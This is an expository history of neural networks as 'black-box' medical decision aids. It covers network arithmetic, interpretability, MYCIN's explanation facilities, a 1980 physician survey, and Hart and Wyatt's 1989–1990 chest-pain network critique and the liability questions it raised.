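# Neural networks as black-box medical decision aids: the early critique and the explanation requirements that followed

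## What a neural network decision aid was, and what "black box" meant

A medical decision aid is a program that takes data about a patient and gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk or a recommendation. The best-known early ones were expert systems such as MYCIN, which reasoned with explicit if-then rules that their builders took down from specialists. From the late 1980s, researchers began to build decision aids from neural networks instead. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The researchers supplied the records of past patients, together with what each patient turned out to have, and a training procedure learned the weights from these examples, so nobody had to write rules.

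Some of these networks were accurate, but a doctor who wanted to know why one had called a particular lump malignant could look only at a table of weights, which was little help. Critics called such a program a black box because its users could see what went in and what came out but could not follow how it got from one to the other. They argued that doctors could neither check nor trust its advice. Legislators later wrote versions of this complaint into law.

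Dybowski (2000) reported in *Neural Computation in Medicine* that the number of neural network articles in Medline, the index of medical literature, rose from 2 in 1990 to 473 in 1998. The most common design in medicine was the multilayer perceptron.

### The multilayer perceptron

The neuron terminology dates from attempts in the 1940s and 1950s to model the brain, and by the 1990s it was mostly a holdover from that work. *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (Dybowski and Gant, 2001) treats the networks as non-standard statistical tools for recognising patterns.

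The inputs are numbers that describe the patient: an age, a laboratory value, a 1 or a 0 for a finding that is present or absent. Between the inputs and the output sits a layer of hidden units, "hidden" meaning only that they are neither input nor output. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the total through the sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that s(−5) is about 0.007, s(0) is 0.5 and s(5) is about 0.993. The output unit then does the same with the values of the hidden units. For n inputs and m hidden units the whole model is:

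hⱼ = s(w₀ⱼ + w₁ⱼx₁ + w₂ⱼx₂ + … + wₙⱼxₙ), for each hidden unit j from 1 to m

y = s(v₀ + v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ)

The output y lies between 0 and 1, and its users read it as the probability of disease.

Finding good values for the w's and v's was the hard part. Minsky and Papert pointed out in 1969 that the learning rule then in use did not apply to networks with more than one layer of weights, and many researchers left the field. Back-propagation, which several groups discovered independently in the mid-1980s, brought them back. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the method. Training starts from small random weights. The program runs each past case forward through the network, compares the output y with the right answer d, and adds up the error E = ½Σ(y − d)² over all the cases. It then works backwards from the output layer,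 using the chain rule of calculus, to find how much E would change if each weight moved slightly. It shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error (Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small step size) and repeats the process, often for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

*Diagnosing Breast Cancer from FNAs* (Ohno-Machado and Bialek, 1998) gives an idea of the scale of a network from this period. The study used 687 samples of breast cells that doctors had drawn through a fine needle. Pathologists had graded each sample from 1 to 10 on nine features, such as clump thickness and the number of dividing cells (mitoses). The network had nine inputs, five hidden units and one output, for malignancy, which gave it 56 adjustable numbers, counting the constants. The researchers trained it on 460 samples and tested it on the other 227.

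### What the hidden units add

Without its hidden units the network shrinks to a single line:

y = s(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

This is logistic regression, a standard method in medical statistics long before networks came into fashion. Dybowski and Gant note that the two are functionally identical, provided that the network trains on the cross-entropy error (a measure that punishes confident wrong probabilities heavily) rather than on squared differences. Its great convenience shows when one rewrites it in terms of odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

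y/(1 − y) = e^(w₀) × e^(w₁x₁) × e^(w₂x₂) × … × e^(wₙxₙ)

In a logistic regression, each finding multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other findings are, so a pathologist can look at that amount and disagree with it. When Ohno-Machado and Bialek fitted a logistic regression to the same breast samples, each extra point for bland chromatin (the texture of the cell nucleus) multiplied the odds of malignancy by 1.97, and each extra point for clump thickness multiplied them by 1.58.

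With hidden units the fixed multiplier disappears. Take an invented network with two yes/no findings, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

h₁ = s(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5)

h₂ = s(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 15)

y = s(10h₁ − 10h₂ − 5)

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 99.2% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 1 | above 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.7% |

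The output is about 99% when exactly one finding is present and about 1% when neither or both are. The presence of x₁ multiplies the odds of disease by about 18,000 if x₂ is absent and divides them by the same factor if x₂ is present. No single weight shows this. Both weights on x₁ are +10, which suggests that x₁ always counts towards disease, but the weight of −10 from h₂ to the output reverses its effect when x₂ is present.

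Logistic regression on these two inputs cannot reproduce the pattern with any weights, because if each finding alone pushes the sum high enough, the two together push it higher. Rumelhart and colleagues used a similar task to show why hidden units mattered. Their network had to recognise whether a row of six on/off inputs was symmetrical about its middle, and no single input is evidence for or against symmetry. With two hidden units, the network learned to do this after 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns.

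A statistician can fix the regression by adding the product x₁x₂ as an input, but has to suspect the interaction beforehand. Sargent writes in *Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches* that networks have the advantage of detecting such relations without anyone specifying them in advance, but the disadvantage of being harder to interpret.

The two-finding network is not really a black box, because we can work out what its hidden units do. Unit h₁ switches on when at least one finding is present and h₂ only when both are, so the output amounts to "one but not both". Rumelhart and colleagues could likewise use the weights of their symmetry network to explain how it worked. Larger networks are harder to explain. Thirty yes/no findings make 435 pairs that might interact and over a billion possible combinations of findings. Each hidden unit blends all thirty findings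 and usually sits somewhere between on and off, so its role can seldom be described as simply as "both present".

Ohno-Machado and Bialek tried to summarize the weights of their breast cancer network with a relevance index, which takes the squared weights attached to an input as a share of all the squared weights. Uniformity of cell size scored highest, at 0.34, and mitoses lowest, at 0.01. Yet an independent pathologist considered mitoses particularly important, and the regression kept mitoses and dropped uniformity of cell size. The researchers concluded that the index gave no insight into the model. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the data rather than the network. Taken alone, uniformity of cell size was also the strongest of the nine predictors in the regression analysis, and it became dispensable only once the other features were included. The importance of a single finding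 is hard to define when findings overlap, but a regression at least lets the analyst see how a predictor's contribution changes as others are added.

### Measuring whether it works

A network can still be tested without examining its inner workings, but the test needs cases that the network has not trained on. A model with many adjustable weights can fit both the real pattern and chance features of its training cases. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes the model do worse on new patients. Duh, Walker and Ayanian (1998) trained networks with two inputs and varying numbers of hidden units on data from an epidemiological study. A network with three hidden units could not fully separate the cases from the controls, while one with five did better, at the risk of overfitting.

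A common precaution was to stop training early. Ohno-Machado and Bialek set aside half of their training cases, watched the error on that half, and stopped training when it began to rise. They did this for thirty random halves to choose a stopping point, then trained the final network on all 460 cases.

For a yes/no verdict, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the test clears. Moving the threshold to raise one generally lowers the other. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is not a neural network, but the same measures apply. At the University of Michigan, they set the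 threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%, and the specificity was 83%. Only about 4% of the hospital visits in the analysis involved sepsis, so false alarms far outnumbered true ones, and just 13% of the flagged visits were real cases.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The breast cancer network reached 0.98 on its test cases. On harder problems, hidden units sometimes improved discrimination very little. *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery* (Tu, Weinstein and McNeil, 1998) compared an early-stopped network with a plain regression on later patients. The network's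 AUC was 0.78 and the regression's was 0.77, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.95. A hospital that chose the network would have accepted its opacity for almost no gain in discrimination.

Calibration is how well predicted risks match actual outcomes, which is separate from how well they rank patients. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Markgraf, Deutschinoff and colleagues (2001), in *Performance of the score systems Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II*, tested the intensive care score APACHE III on 2,661 patients at a German hospital. It ranked them well, with an AUC of about 0.85, but predicted that 14.7% would die when about 18% did. Rescaling the risks with two new coefficients corrected the total number of predicted deaths but left the AUC unchanged, because the patients stayed in the same order.

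### Too complex, or secret

APACHE III is a logistic regression, which a statistician can read line by line. But Markgraf and colleagues could not print its equation, because the company that owned it had not published it, "for commercial reasons". Doctors who used the score therefore knew about as little about how it worked as users of a neural network did, though for a different reason. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as either a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary function.

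People often confuse secrecy with complexity, but the two need different remedies. Publishing a network ends the secrecy, but printing all 56 numbers of the breast cancer network would not have made it easier to follow.

Some decision aids developed after the early networks have also been kept secret. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health records company Epic Systems released in 2018, was a proprietary form of logistic regression. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organizations still used it in August 2025. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests on more than 900,000 patients or visits and found an AUC of 0.65. Wong and colleagues suggest that one cause of the lower AUC may have been the use of antibiotics as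 a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a prediction based on those orders partly reflects what the doctors already suspected.

The second version, from 2022, is opaque both because it adds up the results of many small decision trees and because it is still proprietary. It performed better than the first version at all four health systems in the study. Its complexity may not be the reason, since Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of the method and each site had tuned the new model to its own patients.

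### What it would mean to interpret a model

Dybowski and Gant report the criticism that a neural network's output is unacceptable because a non-specialist cannot understand how the network got there from a patient's data. One can accept that non-specialists cannot understand this without agreeing that it makes the output unacceptable. The criticism also depends on who the non-specialist is, so Dybowski and Gant define interpretability by what the model's intended user can understand. They identify at least three kinds of interpretation.

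One is a summary of how changing each input affects the output. Logistic regression provides this directly through its coefficients. The two-finding network has no such summary because the effect of each finding depends on the other.

Another is a finite set of if-then rules that covers everything the model can do. A decision tree has this form, since every path from the root to a leaf is a rule. The two-finding network can also be written this way by working out the four rows of its table, and researchers later tried to extract rules from much larger trained networks. But a complete set of rules that runs to thousands of lines is hardly easier to read than the weights.

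The last is a sequential explanation of one case, which traces the inference from the patient's data to the output in steps that mean something to the user. Dybowski and Gant's example is the Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities. One can print every multiplication in any neural network, but those steps have no meaning for a doctor unless the hidden units happen to stand for something the doctor recognises.

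A model may offer one of these kinds of explanation and lack the others, so the demand that a decision aid "explain itself" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind. A doctor treating a patient might care most about an explanation of that single case, while a researcher looking for new risk factors would rather have the summary or the rules.

Dybowski and Gant thought a model could be acceptable without being interpretable. They argued that people would generally approve a statistical model for prediction if extensive testing showed acceptable accuracy over a wide range of patients and someone monitored its performance, and they saw no reason to treat neural networks differently. They acknowledged that interpretability does more than satisfy curiosity, because a model's summary or explanation can expose an error by contradicting known facts. Testing can also expose errors, but only if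 the test cases include enough of the patients on whom the model goes wrong.

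## MYCIN and the 1980 survey of physicians

The expectation that a medical program should explain itself predates neural networks in medicine. Much of it comes from MYCIN, an expert system that a Stanford University group began building in the early 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics. Explanation was not its main aim at first. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's developers recall that Edward Shortliffe, who built the first version for his dissertation, added a command called RULE to help him debug the program. When the program asked a question, the command displayed the rule behind it in the programming language LISP. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that showing the rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor.

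A 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, gave the Stanford group a stronger reason to include explanations. His group had written a program that used decision analysis to advise on acute kidney failure, and it made good decisions. But Gorry thought experts could not use and improve such a program directly unless it gave its reasons in terms a physician could understand, because they had to be able to find and correct faulty steps. The Stanford group extended his argument to the doctors who would consult the finished program. By October 1973, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, their first grant application listed explanation as one of three goals.

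### How MYCIN chose antibiotics

A patient with a serious infection often needs treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism. MYCIN was therefore designed to identify the likely organisms and select drugs against them. Most of its knowledge consisted of if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is Gram-negative (as shown by a standard staining test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it is *Neisseria*. The rule has a certainty factor of 0.8, on a scale from −1 (known to be false) to +1 (known to be true).

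The program worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could lead to a conclusion about identity and checked their conditions. If it had not yet determined whether a condition held, doing so became a new goal, with its own rules. Eventually this chain reached a fact that only the doctor could supply, such as a laboratory result, and the program prompted the doctor to enter it.

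A separate step then looked for the fewest drugs that would cover the likely organisms. In *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, Clancey writes that the original code for this step could not explain its choices. The early program could therefore explain its diagnosis but not its prescription until Clancey revised the code.

### WHY and HOW

Randall Davis, a graduate student on the project, turned the RULE command into two commands, WHY and HOW. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how they worked. During a consultation the program kept a "history tree", a record of every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether each rule had succeeded. WHY moved up the tree from the current question to the goal it served, and HOW moved down from a conclusion to whatever had established it. The developers had written all the rules from 60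 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule automatically.

In one sample consultation, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints Rule 037 and an explanation that the answer will help determine the organism's category. The organism already meets three of the rule's conditions because it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.

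The doctor types WHY again and moves up a level. The program needs the category to identify the organism, and it prints Rule 003, which connects the two. The doctor then returns to one of the three conditions and asks HOW the program reached its conclusion about the organism's use of oxygen. Rule 027 had given 0.8 for growth with or without oxygen and 0.2 for growth only without it. When the doctor asks HOW the organism is known to be Gram-negative, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

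This is close to what Dybowski and Gant would later call a sequential explanation of one case. It also has high fidelity, meaning it matches what the program computes, because it shows the rules the program used. A doctor who disagrees can name the rule that seems wrong, such as Rule 037. A neural network has no such rules to show, which became important when critics examined a chest-pain network around 1990.

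### What the rules leave out

A rule can accurately record what a program did without explaining why a doctor should believe the rule. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, encountered this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. One rule tells the program not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bone and discolours the teeth, but nobody had included this reason in the rule because MYCIN could reach the right answer without it. A user therefore could not get the reason by asking WHY, even repeatedly.

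The order of the questions was another gap. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. A student would have found no diagnostic strategy in this sequence. Clancey also found that the certainty factors in rules about causes usually mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement of how important it was to treat for the disease in case it was present, so a doctor could not safely read 0.8 as an 80% chance.

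The program was only partly to blame. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify the rules they followed, the physicians very often could not. An experienced doctor does not think through the chemistry of tetracycline each time a child needs an antibiotic. The rule alone may therefore be enough for a practising specialist, but a student or a doctor outside the specialty also needs the reason for it.

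Adding reasons raises the problem of where to stop, since one can expand the tetracycline rule all the way down to chemical bonding. Clancey thought an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already know. He described a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection. For the rule linking alcoholism to one kind of bacterium, the program's explanation was that alcoholic patients can breathe throat secretions into their lungs and that their resistance to infection is low.

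Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, described a prototype designed to match its explanations to the user's expertise. Users rated their expertise from 1 to 10, and the program skipped the links in a causal chain that were too simple or too complex for them. At level 3, it traced kidney stones to high blood calcium, and the high calcium to an overactive parathyroid gland. If the user asked for more detail, it added the breakdown of bone. Someone first had to write the causes into the knowledge base and grade their complexity by hand. Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, judged MYCIN's rule traces inadequate for most purposes other than helping its builders debug it.

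### The test of its advice

The quality of MYCIN's advice is a separate matter from the quality of its explanations. In two early studies, specialists approved of roughly 75% of its recommendations for patients with bacteria in the blood. The developers were disappointed, because they had wanted a majority of experts to approve at least 90% before they released the program for clinical use. But the specialists knew they were judging a computer, and according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, some of their comments reflected opinions about what computers should do in medicine. There was also no way to tell how a human expert would have scored.

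*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a blinded study designed to deal with both problems. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The researchers collected ten prescriptions for each case: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the prescribers was a program.

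The raters accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions. The five Stanford specialists averaged 55.5%, ranging from 42.5% to 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN also covered every treatable organism, as did only three of the five specialists. The hospital's own doctors also covered every one, but they tended to do so by prescribing several broad-acting drugs at once.

MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80 against 50 out of 80 for the best specialist. With only ten cases, the safer conclusion is that the program performed about as well as specialists on this kind of problem. A later analysis found that any two raters agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters chose penicillin alone, while the other four raters wanted a second drug and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Given this much disagreement,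 the 90% target looks unrealistic for any prescriber.

The raters saw prescriptions in a standard format, without explanations, so the study did not test the value of WHY and HOW. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know whether practising physicians would accept the program or whether it would improve care. Nobody learned either answer from MYCIN. Wyatt writes that doctors never used it routinely and that its developers archived it in the early 1980s.

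### What physicians said they wanted

Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, sent a questionnaire to physicians who had registered for a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980, and 85 of them (90%) completed it before the course. For comparison, the researchers also sent it to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local physicians who did not sign up for the tutorial, and 61 (41%) returned it. Of the 146 respondents, 44% were academics, 45% were in private practice and 11% were still in training.

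Most of the physicians were open to using computers in medicine. On average they accepted 5.5 of eight suggested uses, although surgeons accepted fewer. They expected advisory programs to increase government control and costs, and expected patients to blame the programs for mistakes, but they did not expect the programs to replace specialists. The researchers then asked them to rate 15 statements about what such a program should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

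| An advisory program should… | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 | 0.80 |
| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 | 0.81 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| make tests and treatments more cost-efficient | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| learn automatically from medical experts | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| show common sense | 0.75 | 1.20 |
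| simulate physicians' thinking | 0.64 | 1.16 |
| not reduce the need for specialists | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| take little effort to learn or use | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| respond to voice commands | 0.26 | 1.23 |
| not reduce the need for paraprofessionals | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| greatly reduce what physicians must learn | −0.08 | 1.34 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 | 1.33 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 | 1.31 |
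| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 | 1.13 |

Explanation ranked first, and respondents agreed on it more than on any other item. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate.

The survey shows that physicians wanted explanations more than they wanted infallibility, but not how much accuracy they would have given up to get them. The two items on errors asked whether a program should *never* make one, and a physician who disagreed may only have been conceding that nobody is perfect. No item asked whether a program should be right 95% of the time, or as often as a specialist, and none made respondents choose between an accurate program that could not explain itself and a less accurate one that could.

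The sample is another weakness. More than half of the respondents had chosen to attend a course on medical computing, and most of the other physicians approached did not reply. Teach and Shortliffe admitted in a footnote that they could not generalise with certainty to the country's physicians, but on the next page they saw "no reason to assume" that a national survey would come out very differently. Some of their results support that view. Course registrants had higher hopes for the technology than the comparison group, but the two groups made similar demands of it, as did academics and private practitioners. Half of the registrants filled in the questionnaire again after the course, and they demanded more overall but ranked the items in the same order. These results make it less likely that enthusiasm for computers produced the ranking, but they do not cover the 88 physicians who never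 answered.

I would worry more about who wrote the list.

Teach and Shortliffe drew the survey items from design questions that medical computing experts were already working on, and the physicians could rank only those items. Shortliffe had also spent years building a program that explained its reasoning. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* later cited the survey as confirmation of the MYCIN group's early intuition, but gave the number of physicians as 200 instead of 146.

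The top-ranked statement, that a program should explain its decisions, was also vague. A physician who agreed with it might have wanted a chain of rules, the medical reasons behind them or a reference to a clinical trial. Teach and Shortliffe recommended "understandable and persuasive" explanations, but these qualities can conflict, since a persuasive explanation of bad advice does harm.

The survey recorded what physicians said they wanted from medical programs at a time when hardly any of them could have used one in practice. Shortliffe and Clancey relied on it when they put explanation first in their list of design features in *Anticipating the Second Decade*. The same chapter sets out seven steps for proving a program's worth, which include showing that doctors choose to keep using it, that they follow its advice and that their patients benefit. Shortliffe and Clancey knew of no medical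 program that had passed all seven, and most had been assessed only on whether their decisions matched those of experts. Later experiments would have to test whether explanations changed what doctors did.

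## The chest-pain network behind the black-box critique, 1989–1990

Before Jeremy Wyatt, a British doctor, became a prominent critic of neural networks in medicine, he helped build a decision aid with readable rules. The aid, an expert system called ACORN, helped emergency department nurses decide what to do with patients who arrived with chest pain. Unlike MYCIN, ACORN reached a field trial. About 15 eligible patients came in each week, or some 750 a year, and staff consulted the program at a rate equivalent to 175 to 580 times a year.

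ACORN did little to reduce the delays and inaccuracies in these patients' care. Wyatt later explained that these came largely from a shortage of beds in the coronary care unit, which better decisions could not fix. He also cited a review in which only one of five trials of programs advising on diagnosis showed clear improvements in clinical practice, compared with 33 of 45 trials of programs advising on treatment or prevention. Doctors could evidently read a program's rules and agree with them, yet still benefit little from the program.

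Building a chest-pain adviser by conventional methods had raised problems. Much of the evidence is subjective, since two doctors may describe the same pain differently. Doctors also only partly understand the causes, so a specialist cannot dictate a complete set of rules. Wyatt and Anna Hart, who had co-edited a book on the human side of expert systems, therefore tried neural networks, which need no theory of causes. The networks helped less with the subjective evidence, because they still relied on a doctor's description of the pain.

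### The experiment

Hart and Wyatt used back-propagation to train networks with three or four layers on the records of 174 patients with chest pain. They counted the inputs as a layer, so the three-layer networks had one layer of hidden units, like the breast cancer network described earlier, and the four-layer networks had two. They trained the networks repeatedly, since different random starting weights can produce different networks from the same data, and then tested the best ones on 73 new cases.

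The three-layer network did better. It was right in 70% of the new cases and missed 27% of the patients it should have flagged. Hart and Wyatt, who published the results in 1989, called this performance clinically unacceptable.

Both figures are uncertain. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 5.4 percentage points for the network's accuracy. Two standard errors either way gives a plausible range of roughly 59% to 80% for its accuracy on similar patients. The false negative rate is even less certain because it is measured only on patients with the disease. If 30 of the 73 patients had it (a figure chosen for illustration), the network missed eight of them, and the plausible range is a little over 10% to more than 40%. With so few cases, the three-layer network's lead over the four-layer one may also have been due to chance.

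The training set was also small. A network with 20 inputs and five hidden units, for instance, has 111 adjustable parameters, which is a lot to estimate from 174 patients.

An accuracy of 70% is also less impressive than it sounds. *Use of an Artificial Neural Network for Data Analysis in Clinical Decision-Making* (Baxt, 1990) studied 356 emergency patients with chest pain, of whom 236 had not had a heart attack. A program that ruled out a heart attack in all 356 would have been right 66% of the time and missed every heart attack. Hart and Wyatt called their 70% a "crude" accuracy, which is fair because accuracy counts a missed heart attack and a false alarm as equal mistakes.

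### A missed heart attack and a false alarm

A patient sent home with a heart attack may die of an abnormal heart rhythm that a coronary care unit could have treated. By the late 1980s, such a patient might also have missed the new clot-dissolving drugs, which work best when given early.

Doctors have generally preferred to risk a false alarm, which usually wastes money and takes up a bed. According to *A neural network aid for the early diagnosis of cardiac ischemia* (2002), they admitted patients with chest pain readily, and the vast majority turned out not to have ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. In American coronary care units of the 1980s, the share of patients admitted for chest pain who had had a heart attack ranged from about 12% to 42%.

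False alarms can do physical harm as well. The Independent, reporting on a Sheffield computer program for diagnosing heart attacks, pointed out that clot-dissolving drugs could kill a patient whose sudden pain came from a bleeding stomach ulcer. A false alarm could also have filled a bed that another patient needed, since the coronary care unit at ACORN's hospital was already short of beds.

A little algebra shows how lopsided the decision is. Let p be the probability of a heart attack, M the harm of missing one and F the harm of a false alarm. Sending the patient home has an average cost of pM, and admitting the patient has an average cost of (1 − p)F. Admission is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, that is, when:

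p > F/(F + M)

If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the doctor should admit anyone whose risk is above 5%. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but most plausible values put the threshold far below 50%.

Hart and Wyatt's false negative rate applies to one particular threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the heart attacks but also produced more false alarms, and there were already many. If the network gave only yes/no verdicts, an overall error rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 27% together mean that it wrongly flagged more than 30% of the patients who were not ill.

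Doctors did no better on false alarms. In *A Computer-Derived Protocol to Aid in the Diagnosis of Emergency Room Patients* (1982), their specificity was 67%, so they sent a third of the patients without heart attacks to an intensive-care area. But later figures suggest that doctors in American emergency departments missed only about 2% of heart attacks. The comparison is rough, since those doctors could order tests and keep a patient under observation, but a miss rate of 27% would have been much worse.

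### Inspecting a decision aid and testing it

Hart and Wyatt took up the wider problem in a 1990 paper, "Evaluating black-boxes as medical decision aids". Their argument depends on the difference between inspecting a program and testing it. Reviewers can inspect each part of a transparent decision aid before anyone uses it on a patient. For example, a cardiologist can read a rule about pain that gets worse on breathing in and judge whether it correctly treats the finding as evidence for or against a diagnosis, and whether it gives the finding too much weight. With a black box, reviewers can examine only its training data and its performance on test data. Wyatt and two co-authors returned to these two checks in a chapter of Dybowski and Gant's 2001 book.

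A reviewer can check whether the patients in the training data resemble those the network will help diagnose, or whether the records include hardly any women or people under 40. People with diabetes sometimes have heart attacks with little pain, so a reviewer who finds almost no diabetic patients in the data has reason to distrust the network's output for one. The reviewer can also ask how the hospital established each diagnosis. If some patients went home with a diagnosis of "muscular pain" and nobody followed them up, a few of those diagnoses are probably wrong.

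But these checks concern the data, and a reviewer cannot work out from the data what the network has learned. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* calls experts' inability to say how the training data produced the model's parameters "training opacity", and their inability to say why a given input leads to a given output "inference opacity". Doctors who complain of a black box usually mean inference opacity. Training opacity matters just as much to Hart and Wyatt's argument, because it limits one of their two remaining checks. Learning algorithms can be highly sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the cases, so a reviewer may find ten wrong labels among 174 and still not know whether they harmed the network.

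Testing avoids this difficulty by measuring what the finished network does. It exposes overfitting and gives the error rates a hospital needs, but it can miss several kinds of fault.

Wrong labels can hide a network's errors during testing. If the hospital overlooked the same sort of heart attack in both the training and test cases, a network that also overlooks it will score well. Testers would need a better way of establishing the diagnosis, because more test cases with the same flawed labels would not reveal the error.

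A random test set can also miss rare presentations. If one patient in 100 has an unusual kind of heart attack, the chance that 73 random test cases include no such patient is 0.99⁷³, or about 48%, and the chance that 174 training cases include none is about 17%. Even if the test includes one, the network's answer for that patient is weak evidence of how it will handle the next. A cardiologist reading a set of rules could notice that they omitted this kind of heart attack without waiting for a patient who had it.

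A network that scores well at one hospital may also do worse at another, where the patients may be older or the doctors may mean something else by "severe pain". Even a large test set from the first hospital cannot reveal this. The 1982 protocol had a harder test, on 468 patients at a second hospital, and performed as well as the physicians there. With that many patients, an accuracy of 70% would have had a margin of error of about four points either way, instead of ten or eleven.

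Inspecting a transparent program part by part works only if the parts keep their meaning when combined. Wyatt himself later dismissed as a myth the idea that large rule-based systems can be checked this way, because the role of each rule depends on which other rules are present and certainty factors spread from rule to rule in ways that are hard to predict. A specialist could approve every rule individually and still not know what advice the program would give. Finding out how often a readable program is wrong requires testing, just as it does for a network. Inspection is more useful for finding particular faults, especially ones that affect too few patients to appear in a test.

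Wyatt's example of a successful aid was a program from Leeds for diagnosing acute abdominal pain. It used a simple form of Bayes' rule and 55 findings, and it halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals. Its arithmetic was easy to follow, but those results are much stronger evidence that it helped patients than anything a reviewer could have found by reading the arithmetic.

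### Who would be liable

Doctors also worried about who would pay if a program's advice harmed a patient. Wyatt and the barrister Diana Brahams discussed the legal position in a 1989 article in *The Lancet*, "Decision aids and the law". Lawyers and doctors published at least half a dozen articles on the subject between 1987 and 1989. A key issue, according to Hyman's *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems*, is how to divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the person who acts on the advice.

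One of the two main routes open to a patient in Britain was to sue for negligence, which meant showing that somebody had failed to take reasonable care. English courts judged doctors by whether a responsible body of their peers would have accepted what they did. A doctor who followed a computer's advice in 1989 had hardly any accepted practice to cite. A doctor who had read the program's reasoning and found it sensible could at least claim to have used professional judgement. A doctor who relied on a neural network could cite only its test results, and 73 cases would have been a weak defence.

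The other route was the new Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put into British law a 1985 European directive that made producers strictly liable for defective products. The injured person had to prove that the product was defective and had caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless. It was unclear whether a program that gave advice counted as a product.

The Act also gave producers a defence if scientific knowledge at the time would not have let them discover the defect. The maker of a neural network might have argued that nobody could find a fault in its weights. A patient's lawyer could have replied that proper testing would have revealed the fault without anyone reading the weights. On that reasoning, opacity makes thorough testing more important and does not excuse the producer from doing it.

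Much of the worry has lasted. The law firm Marks & Clerk still names negligence and product liability as the two main areas of law for medical AI. It quotes a warning from Medical Protection, which defends doctors, that clinicians may face a claim whether they reject good advice from an AI system or follow bad advice, though they may have "only a limited grasp" of how the system works.

### How much of the critique was about opacity

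The chest-pain network missed 27% of the patients it should have flagged, which would have been just as unacceptable in a set of rules that anyone could read. The verdict on it therefore did not depend on its opacity. The results also do not show that networks are bad at this task. Baxt trained an equally opaque network on half of his 356 patients, and it identified 92% of the heart attacks in the other half. The two networks are not directly comparable, because his patients were different and he must have had a few more heart attacks to test on than Hart and Wyatt did. But his result makes it hard to blame theirs on the method. The small number of cases, the choice of inputs or the quality of the records could each explain it.

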